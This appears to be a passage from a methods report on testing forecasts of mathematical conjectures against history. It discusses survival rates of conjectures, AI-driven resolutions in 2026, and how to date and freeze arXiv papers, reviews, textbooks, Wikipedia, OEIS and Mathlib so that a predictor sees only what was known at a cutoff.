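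The drawback is that the score mostly depends on how well forecasters judge the pace of mathematics. Someone may correctly judge that a conjecture is almost certainly true and still lose points for expecting a proof 20 years too early. The tester also can't get the probability that a conjecture is true by comparing the forecasts for "proved" and "refuted". In the example, forecasts of 26% for "proved" and 14% for "refuted" imply a 65% probability of truth (26/40), but 80% of the conjectures are true.

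It therefore seems best to ask about both status and truth for every conjecture on a list completed before T. The tester scores all the status forecasts, but scores truth forecasts only for conjectures that have been resolved, and compares them with the baseline for settled conjectures. Nobody seems to have tried this combination on historical conjectures.

### How long famous conjectures last

Real data on waiting times come mostly from lists of famous conjectures. Bergal (2020), in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, describes a list that the research group AI Impacts took from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated in 2020. The group estimated the share of conjectures still open at each age with the *Kaplan–Meier* method, which makes use of open cases:

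$$\hat S(t)=\prod_{t_i\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of conjectures observed to be still open just before age $t_i$, and $d_i$ is the number settled at that age. A conjecture that is still open today counts in $n_i$ only up to its present age. The resulting curve is close to an exponential with a fitted half-life of 117 years. At that rate, about 6% of open conjectures are settled in a decade, compared with 9.5% at the rate of 1% a year that Hisano and Sornette found. Both results are often given as "100 years", but theirs is an average wait, which corresponds to a half-life of 69 years.

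Bergal warns that these waiting times cover only remembered conjectures. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, which would make the estimated wait too short, or if it was especially hard, which would make the estimate too long. Hisano and Sornette suspect that their data are missing many conjectures that took between a few years and a few decades to settle, because people usually list a conjecture only after it has resisted many attempts or turned out to matter.

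This is why a modern list of famous conjectures is a poor source of questions about the past. Fermat's Last Theorem and the Poincaré conjecture would be on any such list, partly because their proofs made news. A conjecture from the 1930s that someone refuted within two years probably would not be. An old list avoids some of this bias, but a tester who chooses it for its later reputation still brings in hindsight. David Hilbert's 23 problems of 1900, for example, are famous partly because of the work they led to. It is better to fix a rule in advance, such as using every problem in a given edition of the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of open problems in group theory that first appeared in 1965. Yao and colleagues found some of their solved problems by comparing successive versions of similar lists, and the same method would work over decades.

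*Math conjectures and their probabilities of survival* (Sempere, 2022) bases its forecast on 206 conjectures from Wikipedia's page of unsolved problems as it stood on 1 November 2022. Sempere left out problems without a substantial article, so the selection still depends on fame, but only on fame that came before the outcomes.

The purpose was to test Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for the chance of something that has never happened so far. If a conjecture has been open for n years, the rule gives it a probability of $1/(n+2)$ of being settled in the next year. The chance that it stays open for m more years is then

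$$\prod_{k=n}^{n+m-1}\left(1-\frac{1}{k+2}\right)=\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

A 20-year-old conjecture has a 32% chance of being settled within a decade, and a 100-year-old one has a 9% chance. At a constant rate of 1% a year, both would have a 9.5% chance. For the whole dataset, Sempere (2023) gave 90% confidence ranges of 11 to 24 resolutions within five years and 23 to 40 within ten.

The rate should fall with age if some conjectures are easier than others. In the invented example, each conjecture has a constant hazard, but the rate for the whole pool falls from 1.4% a year to 1.2% after 40 years because the false ones leave the pool faster. *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved* (Lipton, 2019) describes an argument with a similar result, that a conjecture encountered at a random point in its life has an even chance of lasting at least as long again. This conflicts with a constant rate of 1% a year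 once a conjecture is about 87 years old, and the conflict grows with age. Hisano and Sornette could not tell such models apart with 144 cases.

Sempere planned to check the forecasts after three, five and ten years, but also suggested a faster test, which was to take the Wikipedia page from 2015 and count how many of its problems have since been solved. That would be a small retrodiction of the kind described here, using an old list and keeping the problems that are still open. Sempere didn't do it because looking up the outcomes would have taken too long.

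### A random sample of new conjectures

Most conjectures never become famous, and *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, published in October 2026, is useful here because it starts from ordinary ones. It introduces OpenConjecture, a collection of conjectures from recent mathematics preprints. The researchers filtered the collection to 1,924 conjectures that appeared to be open, drew 200 papers at random, and drew one conjecture from each so that papers with many conjectures didn't dominate. They gave each conjecture to GPT-5.6 Sol, then the unresolved ones to GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, and those still unresolved to GPT-6 Astra Pro.

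| Attempt | Counterexamples | Proofs | Share of counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49 | 33 | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 15 | 11 | 58% |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 6 | 11 | 35% |
| Total | 70 | 55 | 56% |

No expert checked these candidate resolutions. Each was reviewed only by a new instance of the model that had produced it, and 84% were accepted. Some of the counterexamples depend on careless wording. The model producing each resolution was instructed to read the conjecture as its authors intended, but the counterexamples still included the trivial group, which has only one element, and a graph with a single vertex. In the model reviews, a significant share of the counterexamples were judged to be ones the authors had probably meant to exclude. Counterexamples outnumber proofs by only 15, so if 16 of them depend on careless wording, excluding those would put proofs in the majority.

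The sample doesn't show that false conjectures are easier to settle, although the shift from counterexamples to proofs resembles the invented example, in which the false conjectures are settled first. Each new attempt also used a stronger model, and badly worded conjectures are easy to refute, so they would mostly be refuted early. The sample does show that refutations can be common among conjectures too new to be famous. According to the reviewing model, about 60% of the accepted counterexamples from the first two attempts were examples that a specialist would routinely try, so some of these conjectures may never have been seriously tested.

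Other collections from 2026, such as the records of Jin and colleagues, have a different mix. Adamczewski and Bloom tested AI on 68 conjectures that Bloom had selected from 652 open Erdős problems for their interest and difficulty.

| Source | Conjectures | True | False | Not settled | True among the settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | named problems in AI-assisted papers | 329 | 181 | 207 | 65% |
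| *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* | random sample from new preprints | 55 | 70 | 75 | 44% |
| Adamczewski and Bloom | difficult Erdős problems, fixed in advance | 3 | 2 | 63 | 60% |

The true share is 65% in one row and 44% in another, although all the results come from the same year and similar models. (The invented example also used 65%, by coincidence.) The last row has too few resolutions for us to conclude much from it. A base rate taken from any of these collections reflects how that collection's conjectures were chosen.

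### When AI changes the rates

AI has made past waiting times a poor guide to how long conjectures will stay open now. In May 2026, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) reported proofs of 44 out of 492 open conjectures about integer sequences. In October, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given to a model. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 234. At the historical rate of 1% a year, about 40 of 4,000 open problems would be resolved each year, so the claimed solutions amount to almost six years' worth.

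Sempere's five-year check is due in late 2027. If more than 24 of the 206 conjectures have been settled by then, AI may be the reason, and the count will be weak evidence of how well Laplace's rule worked before AI had an effect.

This doesn't affect status questions about 1980 or 2010, because nothing that happens in 2026 can change what was open then. But each new resolution adds to the conjectures whose truth the tester can score. Erdős problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums. In a test frozen at 1950, it would have been a censored case until 2026, when GPT-6 Astra disproved it in one of Adamczewski and Bloom's runs.

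If AI were equally likely to settle true and false conjectures, the selection problem would gradually disappear. In the invented example, 596 conjectures are still open after 40 years. If AI settles half of the true ones and half of the false ones, the true share of all settled conjectures rises from 65% to 76%, closer to the 80% of all conjectures that are true. But if AI finds only counterexamples and refutes all 60 of the false conjectures still open, the share falls to 57%.

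The mix in practice depends on what AI is good at and what people ask it to do. Combinatorics accounts for 10% of the mathematics preprints that Jin and colleagues collected, but 23% of those with substantive AI use. Adamczewski and Bloom note that many of the Erdős problems that AI had solved were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. They also repeat the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that people announce AI's successes but not its failures, so nobody can calculate a success rate. Adding these announced results to a historical list brings back the selection bias that the list was meant to avoid. The tester should fix the list first, look up every conjecture on it as of one stated scoring date, and report the results with and without AI's resolutions.

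## Collecting the papers, reviews and books of the period

After fixing the freeze date and the questions, the tester builds a frozen corpus for the predictor to read. The main difficulty is that a text often keeps its old title and date after someone has changed its wording. No published study seems to have assembled such a corpus for historical conjectures, so the rules here are a proposal, based on how archives and publishers record dates and changes.

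The tester should admit or reject each version of a document separately. Let $a_d$ and $b_d$ be the earliest and latest dates on which version d could have become available. The version goes into the corpus only if

$$b_d\le T$$

If a book's title page gives only the year 1965, $b_d$ is 31 December 1965. The book is acceptable for a freeze at the end of that year, but not for one in June. The tester may therefore leave out a document that was available at the freeze, but won't include a later one because its date was uncertain.

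### Preprints on arXiv

Most mathematicians now post preprints on the server arXiv, which is the easiest source to restore to a past date because it keeps old versions. According to its help page *Submission Version Availability*, each public version has a number and a date stamp and stays on the site permanently. But a link without a version number leads to the latest version.

In July 2014, França and LeClair (2014) posted lectures on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about where a function closely tied to the prime numbers equals zero. The plain link now leads to their August 2024 revision, though the identifier still begins with 1407, for July 2014. In the revision, they removed some incorrect comments and added references to later work, some of it from 2024, that had made progress on questions they left open in 2014. If T is the end of 2020, both changes leak later knowledge. The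 references show which questions proved tractable, and the deletions remove errors that a reader in 2020 would have had to notice.

Authors also rewrite introductions, repair arguments, add notes that someone has settled a conjecture, and sometimes replace the whole text. arXiv asks an author who makes several attempts at a famous proof to submit them as versions of one preprint, even if the content changes entirely. The latest version may therefore contain a different proof from the one online at T.

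The tester should download the last version available at T by its version number and give the predictor only the file, because the paper's web page can include information added after T. For example, the page for the first version of Ginsparg (2017), *Preprint Déjà Vu*, also gives the date of the second version. If an author withdraws a paper, the latest page gives the reason, which may be a fatal error that nobody had found at T. Journal references are a worse problem, because authors can add them without creating a new version or date stamp, as arXiv explains in *To replace an article*. The page for an early version of a claimed proof can therefore show that a journal later accepted it.

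The date stamp can be slightly too early, because it records when the author submitted the paper, and the paper becomes public only when arXiv announces it. arXiv treats papers submitted between Friday and Monday afternoon as one batch, so a paper stamped on Friday evening isn't public until Monday at the earliest, and moderators can hold it for longer. The tester should use the announcement date, or leave out papers stamped in the last week before T unless other evidence shows that they were public. For papers from before November 1997, arXiv often has no early versions. If only a revision survives, the tester should use the revision's date.

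An arXiv date can also be too late. Ginsparg's text went onto arXiv in June 2017, but it had appeared in a journal in October 2016. A late date only leaves a document out of the corpus, but it would be more serious in the status record, because the tester might treat a conjecture as open for eight months after someone had published the answer.

### Journal articles

For a journal article, the tester should distinguish the date the editors received it, the date a preprint circulated, the date printed on the issue, and the date the issue reached readers. The date of receipt doesn't count, because only the editors and referees could read the article then. The printed date is only a guide, since issues can come out late.

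The refutation of the Mertens conjecture illustrates the difference. The conjecture states that $|M(x)|<\sqrt{x}$ for every x above 1, where M(x) is a running total to which each whole number up to x contributes 1, −1 or 0 depending on its prime factors. *Disproof of the Mertens conjecture*, by Odlyzko and te Riele, showed that this must fail for some x, without finding a specific one. The journal article came out in 1985, but the disproof also circulated as a report from te Riele's institute in Amsterdam, and by November 1984 te Riele was answering questions about it in *Some historical and other notes about the Mertens conjecture*. A tester who relied on the journal date might use a freeze date of 31 December 1984 and ask for a prediction of something already public.

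Publishers' own dates need checking too. Himmelstein collected the dates of more than three million biomedical articles and found that publishers often omit the dates they received and accepted an article, and occasionally supply wrong ones. This report has no comparable check for mathematics, but mathematics journals may be no more careful. For older issues, a library's dated receipt stamp is better evidence of when an issue circulated than the date on its cover. Many recent articles go online before they have a volume or page number. The American Mathematical Society's *Mathematical Reviews Policy on Indexing Journals* recommends that this online text be final. If it is, its date is the one to use.

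Publishers also add later information to the web pages of old articles. The online reference list of Spira (1994), *Some zeros of the Titchmarsh counterexample*, includes DOIs, the permanent identifiers that publishers began to attach to articles several years after 1994. The DOIs are harmless, but a link to a correction would reveal an error found after publication. A scan of the printed pages avoids this problem. Corrections published separately should go into the corpus as their own documents, each with its own date.

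### Review journals

For more than a century, mathematicians have followed work outside their specialty through journals that print short reviews of new papers. These reviews are useful for a historical test because a reviewer sometimes recorded a doubt about a proof or explained what a result left open. But a review appears after the paper, sometimes years later.

The oldest of these journals was the German *Jahrbuch über die Fortschritte der Mathematik*. Its first volume covered 838 publications from 1868 but came out in February 1871, according to *The "Jahrbuch über die Fortschritte der Mathematik" as a part of zbMATH Open* (Teschke, 2021). If T is the end of 1869, the whole volume is inadmissible, even though it is labelled 1868. After the First World War the delays grew to as much as seven years, long enough for a reviewer to know whether a paper's main conjecture had been proved or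 disproved. The *Zentralblatt für Mathematik*, a rival founded in 1931, cut the average delay to 0.58 years.

Both journals are now in zbMATH Open, a free database, but its entries for the *Jahrbuch* contain more than the printed reviews. According to EMIS's *The Jahrbuch Project*, volunteers added modern subject codes, keywords and translated titles, and sometimes their own comments and references. The database has since added links from later papers. Any of these additions could hint at what later mattered, so the tester should use a scan of the printed volume instead.

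Until recently, the *Zentralblatt* reviews from before 1984 were available only as scanned images. Gipp, Pluzhnikov and colleagues converted them to text in *Digitisation of scanned reviews from zbMATH Open* (2026). They used language models to separate the reviews on each page and matched 662,720 of them, about 89%, to the right publications. They left out others because the models had produced text that was not in the scans. In some volumes the print is so poor that 1, l and i are hard to tell apart. If a reviewer wrote that a bound holds for every $a_i$ and the database has $a_1$, a strong partial result will look trivial.

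The processing also corrected some misread text, which is risky here because a modern model may fill a gap using mathematics from after T. Gipp and colleagues have published the text from before this step, so a tester can compare the two versions and check the scan where they differ. By the time of their report, editors had approved 31,152 of the reviews, less than 5% of those matched. Only approved reviews are available through the database's automated interface, so a bulk download would miss almost all of the matched reviews.

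*A REST API for zbMATH Open access* (Fuhrmann and Müller, 2023) describes an interface that lets users filter records by time and fetch whatever has changed since their last download. A tester who starts now can save dated copies for future tests, but can't use the interface to retrieve an entry as it stood at an earlier date, such as 1990. The interface also leaves out some abstracts and references for legal reasons.

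MathSciNet is the online form of the American Mathematical Society's *Mathematical Reviews* (1940), which appeared in print from January 1940 until 2012. Its review numbers help with dating because, from 1980, they encode the year and month of the printed issue, according to the American Mathematical Society's user guide *MathSciNet* (2000). *Adding Mathematical Review numbers to your LaTeX file* gives the example MR2025596 (2004i:13026). Issue 80a was January 1980, so 2004i, with the ninth letter, is September 2004. For reviews from before 1980, the tester can look up the volume and issue in a library catalogue; volume 58, number 6, for instance, is December 1979. Reviews from after 2012 have no printed issue, so the tester should exclude them unless a dated copy from before T is available.

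Searching MathSciNet by year doesn't exclude later reviews, because the filter uses the paper's nominal publication date. A search for papers up to 1980 will also find reviews written in 1982. The American Mathematical Society's *Mathematical Reviews Editorial Statement* describes how an entry starts as a bare listing and receives its review later. A paper may therefore be admissible when its review is not. Staff also re-entered the reviews from 1940 to 1979 electronically, and the database links old entries to newer reviews that mention them. The review text should again come from the printed issue.

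### Textbooks

A textbook explains a whole subject in order, so it may be the best source to give a predictor. But a new edition can add later results while keeping the old title, and often the name of an author who died before those results appeared.

Edward Titchmarsh published *The Theory of the Riemann Zeta-Function* in 1951. After his death in 1963, Roger Heath-Brown updated it for a second edition. Suppose that T is the end of 1980 and the question is whether the Mertens conjecture is true. In 1951 Titchmarsh could only treat it as unsettled. Heath-Brown's edition appeared after the disproof, and its reference list includes the article by Odlyzko and te Riele, with the answer in the title. The errata also reveal the answer, since one entry in the University of Oxford's *Misprints in "The Theory of the Riemann Zeta-Function"* adds a missing "the" to "Disproof of Mertens conjecture".

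A tester needs a copy of the 1951 first edition. Heath-Brown put most of the new material in notes at the ends of chapters, but he also corrected small errors in Titchmarsh's own chapters, so deleting the notes and the newer references from his edition wouldn't restore the 1951 text.

Catalogues don't always date or distinguish editions correctly. A bookseller's page dates the second edition of Titchmarsh's *The Theory of the Riemann Zeta-Function* to 1 January 1987, but the book itself has 1986. MacTutor's *Reviews of G H Hardy and E M Wright's Theory of Numbers* lists the fourth and fifth editions under 1979, although the fourth came out in 1960. The tester should take the date from a copy of the book and, if that copy is a later printing, also look for a notice of corrections.

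A later edition of a book can also reveal later knowledge through its arrangement. Hardy and Wright's *An Introduction to the Theory of Numbers* first appeared in 1938. The sixth edition, from 2008, has a new chapter by Joseph Silverman on elliptic curves and their part in the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no two nth powers of positive integers add up to another when n is above 2. Andrew Wiles, who completed the proof in the 1990s, wrote the foreword.

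If a test with a 1980 cutoff used this edition with the foreword, the notes and every mention of the proof removed, the chapter on elliptic curves would still be there, in an introductory book that had not had one for 70 years. A predictor could reasonably guess that these curves had become important to one of the old problems in the book. That would have been a valuable hint in 1980, because Gerhard Frey proposed the route that led to Wiles's proof only in the mid-1980s.

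Later authors often reveal which ideas worked without meaning to. They introduce the necessary definitions early, promote a useful lemma to a theorem, and drop approaches that failed. In 1940, someone working on the four colour conjecture could still hope to rescue Tait's approach, which needed every map of a certain kind to have a round trip along its borders that visits each meeting point once. William Tutte found a map of that kind with no such trip in 1946. Appel and Haken's proof developed Kempe's idea of removing part of a map and putting it back. A modern textbook may give Kempe's idea a chapter and Tait's round trips an exercise, so its reader would learn which approach succeeded even if the book never mentioned the proof.

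Deletion cannot repair the arrangement, so the corpus should contain only editions published by T. It should also contain several books on each subject. Hardy and Wright admitted in their 1938 preface that they had often followed their personal interests, and that the most conspicuous gap in their book was the theory of quadratic forms. Gauss had posed the class number one problem in that theory, so a predictor with no other textbook would be badly prepared for a question about that problem.

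### Translations and collected works

A translation should be included only if it was itself published before the cutoff date. Gauss's *Disquisitiones Arithmeticae* came out in Latin in 1801, in German in 1889 and in English in 1966, so a collection frozen at 1950 can include the Latin and German editions but not the English one. If the predictor can't read the available languages, the tester can commission a new translation from someone who doesn't know which conjecture the test concerns, and have a second person compare it with the original. A current language model is a poor choice of translator because it was trained on later mathematics and may replace an old term with a modern one.

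A volume of collected works contains text from different dates. Srinivasa Ramanujan's collected papers first appeared in 1927, and a reprint in 2000 added a long commentary by Bruce Berndt on later work on them. The tester should give the papers their original dates and date the commentary to 2000. An editor's footnotes, prefaces and cross-references should likewise take the date of the edition that added them. The tester should also compare the papers with their first printing, because editors sometimes correct mistakes in the text.

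### Whose knowledge the corpus represents

Even a complete set of publications would omit much of what mathematicians knew. Bernhard Riemann stated the Riemann hypothesis in an 1859 paper that showed little of the calculation behind it. His private notes contained an efficient method for locating the zeros, but Carl Ludwig Siegel published it only in 1932, so Riemann had evidence in 1859 that journal readers lacked until then. Seminars and conversations leave even fewer records, as with the early doubts about Heegner's proof.

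The tester therefore needs to decide whether to reconstruct the public record or what one specialist knew. The public record is the better default, because anyone can check whether a document was available, and it matches the definition of "known at T" used so far. This choice would exclude Riemann's notes for dates before 1932, and would give the predictor more reading, in more languages, than any individual had.

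A second corpus is useful for comparing a predictor with the published opinion of a particular mathematician. It would contain what was in that person's library, in the languages the person read, along with surviving letters and lecture notes from before T. The two corpora should stay separate, because no one had read both one specialist's private letters and everything in print.

Either corpus will have gaps from the way it was collected. The State and University Library Göttingen's *The Göttingen Digital Mathematics Library contains more than 2 million pages* describes both the digitised core that grew out of the *Jahrbuch* project and a separate project for Russian mathematics. A tester who gathers only the *Jahrbuch* core may leave out much of the Soviet work on a problem. The selection can also introduce hindsight. In or after 1998, the *Jahrbuch* project's organisers chose to digitise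 in full "some important articles" from 1868 to 1942. Articles on an approach that seemed promising in 1910 but came to nothing are less likely to be included.

To measure the gaps, the tester can take every item that a review journal listed under the relevant subject before T and count how many the corpus contains. If the journal lists 400 papers and the tester has found 300, the coverage is 75%. The tester should also calculate coverage by language and decade, since a corpus could contain 75% of the papers overall and still lack almost everything in Russian. This count misses whatever the review journal omitted, and *Mathematical Reviews* does not cover unpublished work.

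### Admission table

The tester should apply the same checks to every document, including those that seem irrelevant to the conjecture, and keep a list of the rejected ones with the reasons.

| Source type | Date to use | Usual contamination | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv preprint | Announcement of the last version up to T | New references, corrected arguments, journal reference on the web page | Download by version number and leave out the page around the file |
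| Institute report | First circulation or library receipt | Revised text under the same report number | Find a copy with a dated stamp |
| Journal article | Final text online, or arrival of the printed issue | Corrections and links added to the web page | Use a scan of the printed pages, or a copy of the online text saved by T |
| Published correction | Its own publication date | Changes merged into the original article | Keep the article and the correction as separate documents |
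| Review | Publication of the review, not of the paper | Late reviews, added comments and keywords, links to newer work | Match the text to the printed issue or volume |
| Textbook | Publication of that edition and printing | Notes, reference lists, unmarked corrections, arrangement | Read the title page and compare the contents with an earlier edition |
| Translation | Publication of the translation | Translator's notes and modern terms | Compare with the original |
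| Collected works | Original date for each paper, volume date for editorial matter | Commentary and corrected mistakes | Compare with the first printing |
| Letters, notes and manuscripts | First public availability | Survival or publication because the author proved to be right | Leave out earlier private material unless the corpus represents someone who had it |

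## Using databases and formal libraries that keep old versions

A tester has to find and date old books and journals one at a time, but some online reference works save every change, so a tester can restore them almost exactly as they stood on a chosen day. Most of these records go back only a few years or decades, however, and even a perfectly restored file can contain mathematics developed long after the conjecture it describes.

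### Wikipedia

Wikipedia saves each edit to an article as a separate revision with a time stamp. The help page for MediaWiki, the software that runs the site, shows how to list a page's revisions from a given moment. To get an article as it stood at T, the tester lists its revisions backwards from T and takes the first result. This would recover the 2015 version of the page of unsolved problems on which Sempere suggested testing Laplace's rule. The revision at T may be vandalism that was soon reverted, so it is safer to take the latest one that had stood for at least a day.

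When a browser displays an old revision of an article, the main text dates from that revision, but pictures and templates appear in their present form. A template is a block of content that many articles share, such as a box listing famous problems. If an editor has since moved a conjecture to the "solved" part of that box, a 2002 revision that calls the conjecture open will show it as solved in the box. Link colours can also reveal later changes, because a link that was red in 2002 turns blue once someone writes the missing article. The tester should therefore download the revision's source text and fetch each template separately as it stood at T.

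### The OEIS and the Erdős problems

Contributors to the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) often add conjectures to its entries, and according to the OEIS Foundation, the encyclopedia keeps the history of each sequence. Adamczewski used these histories to date the 492 conjectures in OEIS Open. A language model matched each conjecture to the text of its entry and identified the proposal date, which was nearly always the day the text entered the database. This dated 489 of the conjectures, and the model rated 443 of its extractions as high-confidence.

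The histories of OEIS entries are less complete before mid-2010. In December 2010 a contributor, M. F. Hasler, pointed out in the OEIS's *Talk:Instructions For Associate Editors* that some histories went back to about 1990 but many had lost every change made before June or July 2010. For earlier freeze dates, the tester has to check each entry's history or use the printed versions of 1973 and 1995.

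The OEIS's *Download* recommends copying a public repository to get the encyclopedia's full content. A file in the repository gives the time of the export, but not of the individual edits, so a conjecture may have been in the encyclopedia for some time before it first appears in an export.

Bloom's website of Erdős problems dates only from 2023. The Internet Archive has dated copies of some of its pages, and since 2025 volunteers have also kept a table of the problems' statuses in a public repository. The tester needs the old pages as well as the old statuses, because the wording changes too. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a collection of problems written in code, gives problem 978 as an example. The original question was whether a polynomial f of degree k takes infinitely many values that are not divisible by the (k−2)th power of any prime. Several attempts to state it formally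 led to extra conditions, including that k is not a power of two. In a test with a cutoff at the end of 2023, a predictor given the new wording would learn of a difficulty that the old wording did not mention.

### Mathlib's commit history

A *proof assistant* is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Lean is a widely used proof assistant, and Mathlib is its main library of definitions and theorems. Lean treats a statement and its proof separately. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, illustrates this with a false version of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean accepts as a statement. This version allows a, b and c to be any natural numbers, which in Lean include 0, so $0^3+0^3=0^3$ is a counterexample. Lean will not accept a proof of this statement, but it cannot detect that the statement differs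 from the one Fermat meant.

Mathlib's contributors store the library in Git, which saves each change as a *commit* with a date and an identifier. To restore Mathlib as it was at the end of 2023, the tester finds the last commit on the main branch before 1 January 2024 and loads its files, which include the version number of Lean needed to run them.

A contributor may write code months before the library accepts it, so the relevant date is when the change joined the main branch. Mathlib began in 2017, but volunteers later translated it from Lean 3 to Lean 4 in a new repository, finishing in 2023. A theorem may therefore have appeared in the old repository years before its first commit in the new one.

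### What Formal Conjectures can date

Formal Conjectures is a public repository of open and solved problems written as Lean statements, first released in May 2025. The latest version of its paper reports 7,559 statements, of which 1,642 are open and 2,923 are solved. The other 2,994 are textbook results, tests and facts that support the definitions. A single problem can produce several statements, so a tester who samples statements at random gives more weight to problems with many variants.

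The maintainers publish frozen snapshots with names such as bench-v1-lean4.27.0. The first part of the name identifies a fixed set of problems, and the second specifies the versions of Lean and Mathlib. A newer Mathlib can change what a statement means or contain a theorem that makes it easy to prove. The maintainers have corrected 291 statements that didn't match the intended mathematics, but they make such corrections only in later snapshots. This suits a historical test, because the predictor should see the mistakes that were there at T.

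The repository's history gives the dates when someone added a statement, changed its wording, or relabelled it from open to solved, but not when a mathematician posed or settled the problem. Since the first snapshot, the maintainers have relabelled 17 of a fixed set of 100 open statements. Thirteen had received formal proofs, one followed from another new result, and three already had answers in the literature. A tester who used the relabelling date as the resolution date would misdate those three.

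The current version of a statement can also reveal the answer. While a proposition P is unresolved, the repository's maintainers list P and mark it as a question. If someone proves that P is false, the maintainers replace it with "not P". A tester who copies today's statement and removes only the label would therefore always give the predictor a true statement.

### Formal proofs of old theorems

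A result can be formalized decades after it was discovered. Andrew Wiles published his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the company's AI model, Claude, wrote a formal proof between 7 and 17 August 2026. The company announced it on 4 September, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic uses Claude to formalize proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, Claude followed a simplified version of Wiles's argument, and a checking program confirmed that the theorem matched the statement already in Mathlib.

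A tester who used Mathlib as a status record would thus have found Fermat's Last Theorem stated but unproved 30 years after Wiles proved it. Even Claude's proof didn't change that immediately, because its code was not yet in a form that could be added to Mathlib. Buzzard, who leads a separate project to formalize the theorem, says that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. For a test of predictions about the theorem, the resolution date is still in the 1990s.

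The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the proof was finished, but mathematicians didn't close an important gap until 2004, with 1,221 more pages, according to *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. On 26 October 2026, the company Axiom Math released the first complete computer-checked proof, described in its *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026).

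Axiom had to resolve 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record, and 机器之心 reports that one flaw was nearly 40 years old. A predictor with a 1990 knowledge cutoff should use the published argument, including its flaws, rather than the repaired Lean version.

For new results the delay can be much shorter. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse. By the autumn, *Formal Conjectures* had reported a formal proof that matched a statement already in the repository. When an AI system finds a proof directly in Lean, as with the 44 conjectures about integer sequences from May 2026, there is no delay because the proof is formal from the start.

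The tester still has to read what the Lean code proves. The papers OpenAI released in October 2026 included 290 results with Lean code, but in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, according to Xena. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary.

### What the files still give away

Deleting a theorem and everything that depends on it from a formal library can fail to recreate a much earlier state of knowledge, because the remaining definitions can reveal later discoveries. Van Doorn (2019), in *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*, stated the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, using an axiom that let him leave out the proofs. The statement needs definitions of the 26 *sporadic* groups, which don't belong to any of the infinite families. At the end of 1964 mathematicians knew only five, all discovered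 in the 1860s and 1870s, and Zvonimir Janko found the sixth in 1965. In a test of whether more exist, with knowledge frozen at the end of 1964, a predictor could find the other 21 in the definitions. The name is also a problem, because Lean lists the statement as a theorem called "classification of finite simple groups" even though the file doesn't prove it.

The location of a file can reveal which methods worked. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem includes 106 files adapted from Buzzard's project at Imperial College London and from a smaller project. Contributors to Buzzard's project already knew the route of the proof they were preparing for. If a predictor frozen at 1980 found lemmas about elliptic curves in a folder named after Fermat, it would get the same hint that it would get from the 2008 edition of Hardy and Wright. Renaming the folder would not remove the hint, because the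 selection of lemmas would still be skewed towards the successful route.

Comments are easier to remove, but the tester has to look for them. The Mathlib file that states Fermat's Last Theorem has a historical note about Wiles's proof, and entries in Formal Conjectures can link to a proof.

### Proving each theorem from the ones before it

Researchers in automated theorem proving have long used a simpler kind of freeze. An *automated theorem prover* searches for a proof on its own, and in a large library it needs help choosing which facts to use. To test a system that makes this choice, researchers put the library in order and allow only facts that come before the target. *ATPboost* (2018) writes the set of facts allowed for a theorem t as

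$$A_t=\{p : p<_P t\}$$

where $<_P$ is the order of the facts in the library. To prove the 500th fact, for example, the system may use the first 499. Without this rule, it could prove a theorem by citing one of its own consequences.

*DeepMath* (2016) worked under this rule with 57,917 theorems from the library of Mizar, an older proof assistant. Previous work had found automatic proofs for 32,524 of them, or 56.2%, and *DeepMath* trained neural networks only on those proofs. Some of the proofs came from facts that people had selected by hand, so the 56.2% does not measure foresight, but it does suggest that many of a library's theorems can be proved automatically from the facts before them, given a moderate computation budget and good hints. A tester could estimate part of $K_b(T)$ the same way, by running a prover from before T on the library as it stood at T.

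The order of a library is only loosely related to the history of mathematics. *Learning-Assisted Automated Reasoning with Flyspeck* (2012) extended the dependencies between theorems to a complete order and assumed that people had developed the library in that order. Even a library's true order would show only when people formalized each theorem, not when it was first proved. Mizar's library contains both quadratic reciprocity, which Gauss first proved in 1796, and Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about voting, from around 1950. If someone formalized Arrow's theorem first, a rule that allows any earlier theorem in the library would allow it in a proof of Gauss's. The facts just before a target theorem are often lemmas that someone wrote for its proof, so they can reveal an outline of that proof.

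The rule is not enough for language models, which may have learned a later theorem in training even if the tester removes it from the library. Recent benchmarks therefore use open problems and, once someone solves one, rely on the dates of the models' training data. Adamczewski suggests excluding conjectures resolved before a model's training cutoff and comparing all models on the rest, so that no model is tested on an answer it could have learned.

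### Questions that suit an exact freeze

| Record | Earliest useful freeze | How to restore it | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 2001 | Source text of the last suitable revision before T | Current templates and links |
| OEIS | Mid-2010, earlier for some entries | History of each entry | Missing early changes |
| Erdős problems | 2023 | Archived pages and the status table | New wording and late status changes |
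| Mathlib | 2017 | Last commit on the main branch before T | Lemmas written for known proofs |
| Formal Conjectures | May 2025 | Frozen snapshot, or last commit before T | Late relabelling and inaccurate statements |

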